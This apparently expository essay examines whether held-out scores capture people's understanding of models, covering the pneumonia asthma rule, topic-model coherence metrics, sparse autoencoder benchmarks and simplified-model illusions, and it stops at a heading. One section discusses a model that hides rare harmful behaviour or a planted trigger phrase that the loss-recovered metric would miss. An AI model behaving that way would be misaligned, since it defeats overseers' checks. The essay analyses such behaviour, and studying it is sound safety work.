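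$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer does this by offering the agent a choice. For example, a robot might face a door that sticks 30% of the time. The robot succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then sticks at most $k$ times in 100 attempts, or if it presses a blue button and the door then sticks more than $k$ times. A capable robot presses blue when $k$ is small and red when $k$ is large. It switches when $k$ is near 30, so the observer can infer that the door sticks about 30% of the time.

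For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.105 when $n$ is 51 and 0.033 when $n$ is 501. For a rare event with $P = 0.01$, the bound at $n = 51$ is 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the premise without learning about rare events. Rare events also contribute very little to an average log-loss.

The same paper proves that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes needn't have learned any of these probabilities. This result doesn't apply directly to language models, because a model that reports accurate next-token probabilities has learned at least those. But the result shows that success at single steps and at long sequences of steps can require very different amounts of knowledge.

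The conditions may be somewhat looser in practice. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. Their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe. It also covers agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half.

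An agent that does well at ordinary tasks may still not meet the theorem's premise. The proof needs only a small set of goals, but they are odd, like making a door stick at most 30 times in 100, and few developers would test for them. Richens and colleagues also say that the theorem shows only that someone could extract a world model from the agent's choices, and that the agent may not use this model to plan.

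The theorems also imply that an agent without an accurate world model must do badly on at least one change or goal in the required set. The taxi detours are an informal example, since they revealed a flaw that didn't show up on ordinary routes. But the theorems don't identify which change or goal it will be, so evaluators still have to find it.

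## Why can a high-scoring model remain opaque to people?

A model can predict well, and even contain the right rules, without anyone being able to follow how it reaches its answers. Held-out scores don't measure this second kind of understanding, people's grasp of the model, because nothing inside the model enters the calculation. The argument has three steps:

1. On a fixed test set, a score depends only on the model's outputs and the labels, so it has the form $S(f) = s\left(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n);\, y_1, \dots, y_n\right)$. This is true of log-likelihood, sensitivity and specificity, and also of accuracy and AUC.
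2. Two models can have very different internals and still give the same output for every input.
3. Two such models must have the same score on every metric of this form. If people can follow one of them and not the other, no value of the metric shows which is which.

A well-chosen stress test can separate underspecified models, but no test of outputs can separate models that agree on every input.

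The argument does not rule out a statistical link between a model's scores and how easily people can follow it. Models with better scores might tend to be easier to follow, or harder, and only experiments with people can show whether either is true.

### A short rule and a large network

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, build the absolute value function from two units of a neural network. Each unit returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise:

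$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

Anyone can check this rule by hand. But each unit can also be split into three without changing the result, for example

$$\max(0, x) = 0.9\max(0, 2x) - 0.5\max(0, 4x) + 0.24\max(0, 5x)$$

A network with two ReLU units can compute $|x|$ exactly. Each unit can be split into three that together give the same output, because their sum is $1.8x - 2x + 1.2x = x$ for a positive input $x$ and 0 otherwise. After seven rounds of such splitting, the network has 4,374 units and still returns exactly $|x|$. It scores the same as the two-unit network on any test, but nobody could see the rule by reading its weights.

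A person could plot the large network's output against a single input and recognise the shape, but this doesn't work for a model with hundreds of inputs. Someone who knew that the two networks were equivalent could use the short formula to predict the large network's output, yet still be unable to follow its calculation. A test score can't establish that equivalence because it covers only the test cases.

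Ordinary training doesn't seem to find the short rule. Lehman and Stanley trained networks with four layers of 20 units on samples of $|x|$. The networks matched the function on the interval the samples covered but didn't extend it systematically beyond that interval. Networks as small as the hand-built one failed to learn the function at all.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

It is usually hard to see what each unit in a network contributes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses a kind of network that makes this easy. The network takes the coordinates of one pixel and returns that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture that shows its entire behaviour. Plotting an internal unit's output at every pixel likewise shows what that unit computes.

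One such network, from the website Picbreeder, draws a skull. Picbreeder's users bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. The researchers trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull using gradient descent, the standard method, and its picture looks identical to the original.

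The evolved and trained networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units form a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two halves of the face don't become symmetric until the final layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing any one weight in the trained network only distorts the picture.

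One objection is that the trained network may contain tidy components but spread each of them over many units, so that no single unit reveals it. Kumar and colleagues looked for such components with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull image still became distorted, while the evolved network's still varied in sensible ways. These results make the objection less likely to be right, though there are many other ways to redescribe a network's activity.

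One pair of networks is enough to support the argument's second premise. It is much less clear how far the contrast applies to large models, because each of these networks draws one picture and the evolved ones came from many generations of human choices. Kumar and colleagues don't offer a way to produce such orderly internals in a language model.

Kumar and colleagues give examples of what disorder might look like in a language model. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have had a single procedure for adding, or only enough separate ones to cover both cases. They also cite research finding that Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule that something around 40 plus something around 50 is around 92, which a person who saw only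 the answer would have had no reason to suspect.

Internals that make no difference to a model's current score can matter when someone modifies the model. Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the skull paper, trained both kinds of network to open and close the skull's mouth 30 times, using only the pixels around the mouth. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the conventionally trained network's face gradually degraded. The evolved network's advantage depended on the change suiting its organisation. Both kinds did badly when trained to paint an arbitrary X on one side of the skull.

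### What it means to follow a model

The evolved skull network is readable in the sense that a person can say what its parts do. This is only one of several meanings of interpretability that Zachary Lipton distinguishes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

| Sense | What a person can do | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | Any model with enough parts, including a linear one |
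| Decomposition | Give a plain meaning to each input, weight and step | Models whose inputs are themselves obscure |
| Algorithmic transparency | Know how training behaves, for instance that it will reach a single best solution | Deep neural networks |
| Explanation afterwards | Learn something useful about a prediction without following the mechanism | Explanations that are plausible but wrong |

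A single model can be transparent in one of these senses and opaque in another. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million endpoints. A person can follow one patient through it in 20 steps, but nobody could take in the whole tree. A linear model gives each input just one weight, but that weight can be hard to interpret because it depends on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

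Explanations produced afterwards include written reasons, similar past cases and heat maps of the pixels that most affect the output. Developers can add them to an opaque model without lowering its accuracy, but they may not describe what the model does. Lipton compares this with college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to qualities such as leadership. Journalists and social scientists say these explanations often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Heat maps can also change greatly when an image is moved by a single pixel.

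Lipton also infers that people ask for interpretability when a model's test score doesn't reflect the real consequences of using it. If the score captured everything they cared about, they could choose the model with the best score. An employer, for example, wants a hiring program to be ethical and legal as well as to pick productive staff, but can't easily write ethics and legality into a formula. On this view, a readable model is valuable as a way to check for the things the score leaves out, not for its own sake.

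### The asthma rule

A well-known case of such a mismatch comes from a US project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which bases its predictions on a weighted sum of the patient's features.

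Another team member's system learned plain if-then rules from the same kind of data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the system's rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for people with pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that a smaller share of them died than in the general population.

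A held-out test could not reveal the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. A safer model would even have scored worse. Suppose that 8% of asthmatic patients died with intensive care and that 20% would have died without it. Admission decisions should be based on the 20% figure. But on the held-out asthmatic patients, a model that predicts 20% has an expected log-loss of 0.33, compared with 0.28 for a model that predicts 8%.

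The team inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, although nobody demonstrated this. They could have fixed it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they decided against using the networks because there might have been similar patterns that no rule had exposed. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

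The worry about other patterns turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible kind of readable model to one of the old datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. If $p$ is the probability of death, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{jk}$ is a heat map for a pair of features (the model used only ten pairs). Because the model adds these contributions together, a doctor can inspect each graph separately and redraw one that looks wrong.

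The asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the 1990s project had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and get more of it. A strange flat stretch in the heart rate graph led them to discover that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had treated every value in that range as normal and recorded it as 0.

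A stress test could in principle have exposed the asthma problem in a neural network, by switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for many patients and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Testing each of the 46 features this way is feasible. But the effect of a feature in a neural network can depend on all the others, and there are soon too many combinations to check. In the additive model, a person can find the effect of asthma in one place.

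Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the asthma effect, because it makes the forecasts more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to send home should not keep it. The same model, with the same held-out score, is therefore right for the insurer and dangerous for the hospital. The readable model showed people a pattern to ask the doctors about, but it didn't show why asthmatic patients survived more often or which use was safe.

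### Topics that predict well but make less sense

The pneumonia case is a single example. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested experimentally whether topic models with better held-out likelihood are also easier for people to interpret. People use topic models to find themes in large collections of documents.

A topic is a probability distribution over words. One topic might give high probabilities to "film", "theater" and "director", and another to "market", "store" and "consumer". The model treats each document as a mixture of topics, so the probability of a word $w$ in document $d$ is

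$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{z} p(w \mid z)\, p(z \mid d)$$

where $z$ ranges over the topics. Nobody tells the model what the topics should be. It adjusts them to make the training documents probable, and researchers then look at the most probable words in each topic and give it a name. Before this study they commonly compared models by held-out likelihood and simply assumed that the topics were meaningful.

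The researchers compared three types of model. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumption about how topics are distributed across documents. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that the proportions of different topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows some topics to occur together more often than others. The researchers fitted each type with 50, 100 and 150 topics to two sets of articles, 8,447 from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia, for a total of 18 models. They held out 20% of the documents for testing.

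Two tasks measured whether the topics made sense to people:

- **Word intrusion.** A participant sees a topic's five most probable words mixed with one that is improbable in that topic but common in another, and has to pick the odd one out. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" this is easy. The score is the share of participants who find the intruder, and guessing would give 17%.
- **Topic intrusion.** A participant sees a document's title and opening sentences with four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the model's main topics for the document and one is an intruder. The score is the logarithm of the weight that the model gave to the intruder, divided by the weight that it gave to the participant's choice.

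The second score is zero when the participant finds the intruder. If the participant instead rejects a topic that the model weighted at 30% of the document, and the intruder's weight was 0.3%, the score is $\ln(0.003/0.3) \approx -4.6$. The score is therefore lowest when people reject a topic to which the model gave a large weight.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Eight people did each job, which contained ten tasks and paid between 7 and 15 cents.

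| Corpus and number of topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 | **−7.321** | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| *New York Times*, 100 | −7.276 | **−7.265** | −7.283 |
| *New York Times*, 150 | −7.248 | −7.247 | **−7.238** |
| Wikipedia, 50 | **−7.526** | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | −7.463 | **−7.439** | −7.475 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | −7.427 | **−7.387** | −7.436 |

The table gives the held-out log-likelihood per word, with the best value in each row in bold. The CTM was best in three of the six comparisons. A second predictive measure sorts the vocabulary by predicted probability and finds the average position of the words that actually occur. The CTM was best on this measure in five of the six comparisons.

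Human judgments ranked the models differently. LDA did best on word intrusion in most cases, and the CTM did worst. LDA and pLSI also generally beat the CTM on topic intrusion. Within each type of model, versions with higher likelihood tended to score lower on word intrusion. The researchers attribute this to topics becoming too fine-grained as their number grows.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the traditional metrics are negatively correlated with topic quality, but their data better support a weaker claim. The largest gap between model types in any row of their table is 0.048 nats per word, or perplexities of about 1,615 and 1,695, so the models that people preferred were only slightly worse predictors. For each model type and corpus, the trend rests on just three models, and the topic-intrusion scores for LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics. The word-intrusion task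 may also be unfair to the CTM, because an intruder from one of its topics can fit quite well in a closely related topic, even though both topics make sense.

The study has a few clear counterexamples, which are enough to refute the assumption that a better likelihood guarantees more meaningful topics. It doesn't establish that improving a model's likelihood generally makes the model harder to interpret.

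### Replacing people with a coherence score

Paying people to judge every new model is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a calculation that would agree with them. The one that became standard, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large reference collection. For two words,

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\ln P(w_i, w_j)}$$

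where $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the probability that both words appear in the same short stretch of text, usually ten words. The score is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only ever occur together. A topic's coherence is the average over pairs of its top words. A 2014 study found that such scores went up and down with human judgements, and the field largely stopped asking people.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers that introduced newer topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none tested this systematically with people. The earlier evidence that NPMI, an automated coherence score, correlates with human judgement came from older types of model.

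The researchers therefore compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. For each type of model, they tried 164 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest NPMI, as a developer using the metric would. At least 15 people then judged each topic, because the researchers calculated that the eight used in Chang and colleagues' study were too few to detect differences reliably. Some did the word intrusion task, and others rated on a three-point scale how related the words were.

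D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI and LDA clearly second, but the human evaluations produced no clear ranking. D-VAE did better on word intrusion, LDA did better on the ratings, and the human scores for all three models were close together. The rank correlation between NPMI and people's scores for individual topics ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the reference collection.

Hoyle and colleagues also measured how often an automated score would mislead someone choosing between models. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. When NPMI or a similar coherence metric found a significant difference between the sets, people's scores showed no meaningful difference in 19% to 48% of cases. Automated coherence therefore had a positive predictive value of 52% to 81% for meaningful differences in people's scores.

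Part of the reason is that NPMI gives rare words higher scores. Suppose two words each appear in 1% of passages, and half the passages with one also contain the other. Their NPMI is 0.74. If each word appears in only 0.01% of passages and the overlap is still half, it rises to 0.86. D-VAE's topics were full of rare words, and participants said they knew the words only 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. One of its topics, with stock-market abbreviations such as "otc", "qtr" and "6mo", had a very high NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of only 1.6 out of 3. Leaving out the people who didn't know the words improved D-VAE's human scores, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

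The human tests have problems too. One LDA topic contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "weeks". Only 23% of people found the intruder word, barely better than guessing, yet anyone who knew that the newspaper prints property listings would recognise the topic at once. Most people who use topic models are specialists studying documents in their own field, and they can understand topics that are opaque to paid strangers.

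Later studies have found similar disagreements. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) tested several models on a specialised collection. BERTopic did very well on word intrusion (0.90) despite having the second-lowest automated coherence. However, the confidence intervals were too wide to show firmly which model was best. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) examined topics whose vocabulary changes over time and found that the link between coherence scores and human judgement varied a lot with the model and the dataset.

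Some researchers now want to use language models as judges. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) proposes language-model metrics for coherence, repetition, diversity and how well topics fit their documents. *ProxAnn* (2025) tests what people use topics for, which is working out what category a group of documents belongs to. It has both people and a language model name the category, and in its examples the names are consistent. A language model may well prove a better stand-in for people than word counts, since it can recognise a property listing. But NPMI scores also matched people's judgments when researchers first checked them, and problems arose when researchers applied NPMI to new kinds of model without checking again.

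### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Caruana and colleagues open their 2015 paper by saying that machine learning often involves a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed that this is a general rule in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on carefully prepared tabular data, in which each column has a clear meaning such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use.

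Rudin also argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains some models that people can read. This gives developers a reason to look for one but doesn't prove that one exists. It also explains how readable models could score as well as opaque ones even though developers rarely end up with them. Training for a better score doesn't favor the readable models in the set.

The pneumonia data fit her view, and so does a much larger dataset that Caruana and colleagues used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives each model's AUC on held-out patients.

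| Model | Can people read it? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was best on one task and practically tied for best on the other. Logistic regression, the simplest readable model, was worst on both, so how much accuracy people give up for readability depends on which readable model they use.

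This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the 1990s project had two pneumonia datasets, and the neural networks' large advantage over logistic regression (0.86 to 0.77) was on the one not shown in the table. On the dataset in the table, the networks had led by only about 0.02, so a readable model had a small gap to close. Second, the return-to-hospital model had more than 4,000 terms, far too many for anyone to read, so people could decompose it but not simulate it, in Lipton's sense of those words.

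Doctors can still interpret the model's prediction for one patient if they sort the terms by how much each adds to the risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top terms included 40 inpatient visits, 19 of them in the last year. These terms explain the prediction quite well, but reading them doesn't check the whole model. A pattern like the asthma rule could be among the thousands of terms that nobody has looked at.

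For images, the case against a trade-off is much weaker. An additive model is readable because each of its inputs means something. The 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph mean almost nothing individually, so people could read every graph in a model with one graph per value and learn nothing. The model would also classify poorly, because moving a cat a few pixels changes nearly every value. Rudin and her collaborators have built image classifiers that identify a bird by matching parts of the photograph, such as the beak, to parts of training photographs, and they do so nearly as accurately as ordinary networks. But an ordinary neural network still calculates how similar two parts are, so people can see which beak the model matched but not why it counted the two as alike.

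Developers can design more meaningful inputs for a simple model by hand, but this can make the model harder to understand. Lipton cites a case with medical records over time, in which linear models came close to a neural network's performance only after the inputs had been processed so heavily that the weights no longer had a plain meaning.

The performance gap between readable and opaque models is largest for language. The word-sequence models that Jurafsky and Martin fitted to the *Wall Street Journal* are tables of counts, so anyone can look up why such a model gives "York" a high probability after "New". Neural language models predict text far better than these tables, and nobody has built a readable model that predicts it nearly as well. Lipton warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system able to match people at complex tasks, and that using transparent models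 to gain doctors' trust in the short term could hinder better care. For images and text, most researchers therefore accept an opaque network and try to explain it after training.

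## Can understanding itself be scored?

"Understanding" here means people's grasp of the model. Researchers who explain a network after training need a way to check whether the explanation is right. Most of the scores they use are familiar ones, such as log-loss, sensitivity and accuracy, but here they measure how well the explanation predicts the behavior of the model, or of some part of it, rather than events in the outside world.

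### The fraction of loss recovered

To test an explanation of one part of a network, researchers can replace that part's output with whatever the explanation implies, run the network on held-out text and see how much the loss rises. They usually report the result as the fraction of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{substitute}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

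The baseline is the loss when the part contributes nothing, typically because researchers have set its output to zero. An explanation that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that leaves the loss unchanged scores 1.

Suppose the baseline loss is 8.0 nats per token, the model's own loss is 3.0 and the loss with the substitute is 3.25. The fraction recovered is 4.75/5, or 95%, but perplexity has risen from 20.1 to 25.8, an increase of 28%. If the model follows a scaling law in which the exponent for parameters is 0.3 and the parameter term contributes 0.25 nats to its loss, then a model with a tenth of the parameters would also have a loss of about 3.25.

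The percentage also depends heavily on the baseline. Setting a whole layer's output to zero can damage a network so badly that almost any substitute looks good by comparison. With the same model and substitute, a baseline of 13.0 would give 97.5% and a baseline of 4.0 would give 75%.

### What the unexplained part may contain

A more serious objection is that the unexplained remainder may include the behaviour people most need to know about. A model might act as a helpful assistant except on one input in a million, where it does serious harm. Suppose someone explains it as "a helpful assistant" and substitutes a model that is always helpful. Even if the substitute loses an extra 10 nats on each harmful case, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats. With the 5-nat range from the example above, the explanation recovers 99.9998% of the loss. If the test data contain no harmful cases, the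 explanation can recover 100%.

Defenders of the metric reply that to recover 99.9% of a language model's loss with an explanation people can follow, researchers would have to work out most of the model's mechanisms. A model that waits for an opportunity to do harm has to check for one on many ordinary inputs, so the explanation would probably cover the mechanism that does the checking. This is plausible if the harmful behaviour comes from elaborate reasoning, but less convincing if someone has planted a trigger, such as a particular phrase, that a small part of the network can recognise.

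The reply also depends on people being able to follow the explanation, which loss recovered doesn't measure. A copy of the network would recover all of the loss but explain nothing. The metric is therefore more useful for tracking research progress than for guaranteeing safety. Someone who wanted a guarantee could run the explanation instead of the network. No part of the running system would then be unexplained, but they would have to accept the higher loss.

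### Describing what a feature responds to

Loss recovered is a standard score for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for looking inside language models. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, called activations, and a single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list $x$ as a longer list $h$ in which most entries are zero, then reconstructs $x$ from $h$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic design:

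$$h = \max(0,\, W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\text{training loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes entries of $h$ towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers call each entry of $h$ a feature and say it fires when it isn't zero. They hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or the names of professions. A person or another language model then looks at examples where the feature fires and writes a description of the feature.

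A feature's description works as a classifier, because it predicts which tokens will make the feature fire. Suppose a feature fires on 1 token in 1,000, and its description has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a million tokens, the feature fires 1,000 times, and the description correctly predicts 900 of them. It also wrongly predicts firing on 9,990 of the other 999,000 tokens. So only 900 of its 10,890 predictions of firing are correct, or about 8%.

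This is the prevalence problem from medical testing, and the choice of test examples can hide it. A random sample of text contains few firings, so evaluators often take half the test set from the inputs that make the feature fire most strongly. At a prevalence of 50%, when it predicts firing, the same description would be right 99% of the time.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 metrics that researchers have used, or could use, to score such descriptions. In one example, a neuron fires only for pets, and the test set has six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

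| Description | Sensitivity | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| "Cat" | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| "Pet" (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Animal" | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Intersection over union divides the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the description applies by the number where either is true. Of the three measures, only this one identifies the right answer. A common check of a description is to show people the inputs that make a neuron fire most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only sensitivity, so it can't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

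They turned this example into two sanity checks. One removes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the description too narrow, and the other adds positive labels at random until their number doubles, which makes it too broad. A metric passes a check if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

Sensitivity, precision, accuracy and AUC each failed at least one check. So did balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is meant to handle rare positives. A perfect description of the feature that fires on 1 token in 1,000 labels 1,000 tokens in a million as positive. Doubling the number of positive labels adds 1,000 false positives among the 999,000 negatives. Sensitivity stays at 100% and specificity falls to 99.9%, so balanced accuracy drops by only 0.0005. But half of the positive labels are now wrong, and intersection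 over union has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The five metrics that passed were intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines sensitivity and precision), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when half the sample came from the strongest firings. The researchers also tested how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, using neurons whose correct descriptions they already knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, intersection over union 0.81 and sensitivity 0.67.

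Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing the checks necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. Even a perfect score would cover only what makes a feature fire, not how the feature affects the model's output, which someone would need to know to predict or change the model's behaviour.

### Do better reconstructions make more useful features?

Developers of sparse autoencoders have mostly compared designs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues explain that this can't be enough, because an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but people would learn nothing from it.

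Researchers trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics, some of which resemble practical tasks. One task is to remove dangerous facts about biology from a language model without removing other knowledge. Another uses a classifier that should identify people's professions but also relies on gender, and measures how much of this bias disappears when the researchers switch off the features most associated with gender.

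Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other metrics. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and specific features together, was slightly worse at reconstruction than some other designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Increasing the number of features generally improved loss recovered for every design, but made most designs worse at separating concepts.

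One reason is absorption. A feature for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%, because features for more specific things fire instead. Training for sparsity encourages this because fewer features are active, but it makes the "starts with S" feature misleading to anyone who relies on it. On several of the tasks, simpler methods still beat all the autoencoders.

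The benchmark's metrics are also proxies, and some are poor. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped build the benchmark, audits six of its metrics and concludes that researchers should stop using two: the test with gender and profession, and a related test of whether switching off the features for one category leaves others intact. When researchers switched off 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin also tried the metrics on artificial data whose true features he knew. When many features were switched off, the gender and profession score was lower for autoencoders that had recovered the true features better.

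This weakens the case for Matryoshka, since two of its five wins were on these metrics. The main SAEBench results come from switching off 20 features rather than 500, but Chanin saw the gender and profession score fall during training for two of four autoencoders even when only 10 features were switched off.

The remaining metrics distinguish very different autoencoders better than similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka with three random seeds each and calculated 34 scores for each. Only seven scores distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Developers usually compare small variations on one design, so they can easily mistake luck for progress. They can measure reconstruction precisely, but it is a poor guide to usefulness, and their measures of usefulness are too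 noisy for these comparisons.

### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

Some researchers explain a network by building and studying a simplified version of it. Before trusting the simplified version, they check that it gives the same answers as the original on held-out data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two can agree on held-out data but disagree on other kinds of data.

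Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, such as "( [ ] )", in which each closing bracket has to match the latest opening bracket still open. The 200,000 training sequences had 20 kinds of bracket and were nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to look back to the right opening one. They simplified the numbers that determine where the network looks, keeping only the directions in which those numbers varied most on the training data.

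When reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Anyone who used the simplified network to predict the original's behavior would have expected errors that the original didn't make.

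Another simplification led to the opposite, more dangerous mistake. The researchers restricted the network's attention to one earlier bracket instead of several. This version closely matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. On those it was slightly more accurate, so someone studying it would have underestimated how often the original fails.

Friedman and colleagues found that the compressed network kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer details. Features that vary little on familiar data can still matter on unfamiliar data. Including unfamiliar data when building the simplification might help, but only for the kinds that someone thinks to include.

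A similar gap appeared in networks trained on Java to predict the next character of computer code. The simplified versions matched the original networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the same function, where simplifying one component cut agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java caused no noticeable gap. The networks were all small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the problem in large language models is unknown.

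Explanations can therefore be underspecified, just as models can. Several may agree with a network on the test set, and the score doesn't show which will still agree with it under new conditions.

### People predicting a model's outputs

Researchers can also test people directly. A participant studies a model and then predicts its output on new inputs. If $g_i$ is the participant's guess for input $x_i$ and $f(x_i)$ is the model's actual output, the average error is

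$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|g_i - f(x_i)\right|$$

Testing whether people can simulate a model measures one of Lipton's senses of interpretability. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used such a test in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. The models predicted New York apartment prices from either two or eight features, and only some participants could see each feature's weight.

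People who saw the weights of a model with two features were best at predicting its outputs. But they were no more likely than others to follow the model's predictions when making their own price estimates. Participants who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Catching mistakes is one of the main reasons to want a readable model, so a high score for predicting a model's outputs can be a misleading measure of what people can do with their understanding.

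The test also depends on which inputs the researchers choose. If the model flags very few of them, a participant can score well by always guessing "not flagged". Nobody could predict a language model's answers word for word, so testers have to ask narrower questions, such as whether the model will refuse a request. A participant who predicts refusals well might still be unable to predict much of the model's other behaviour.

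### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

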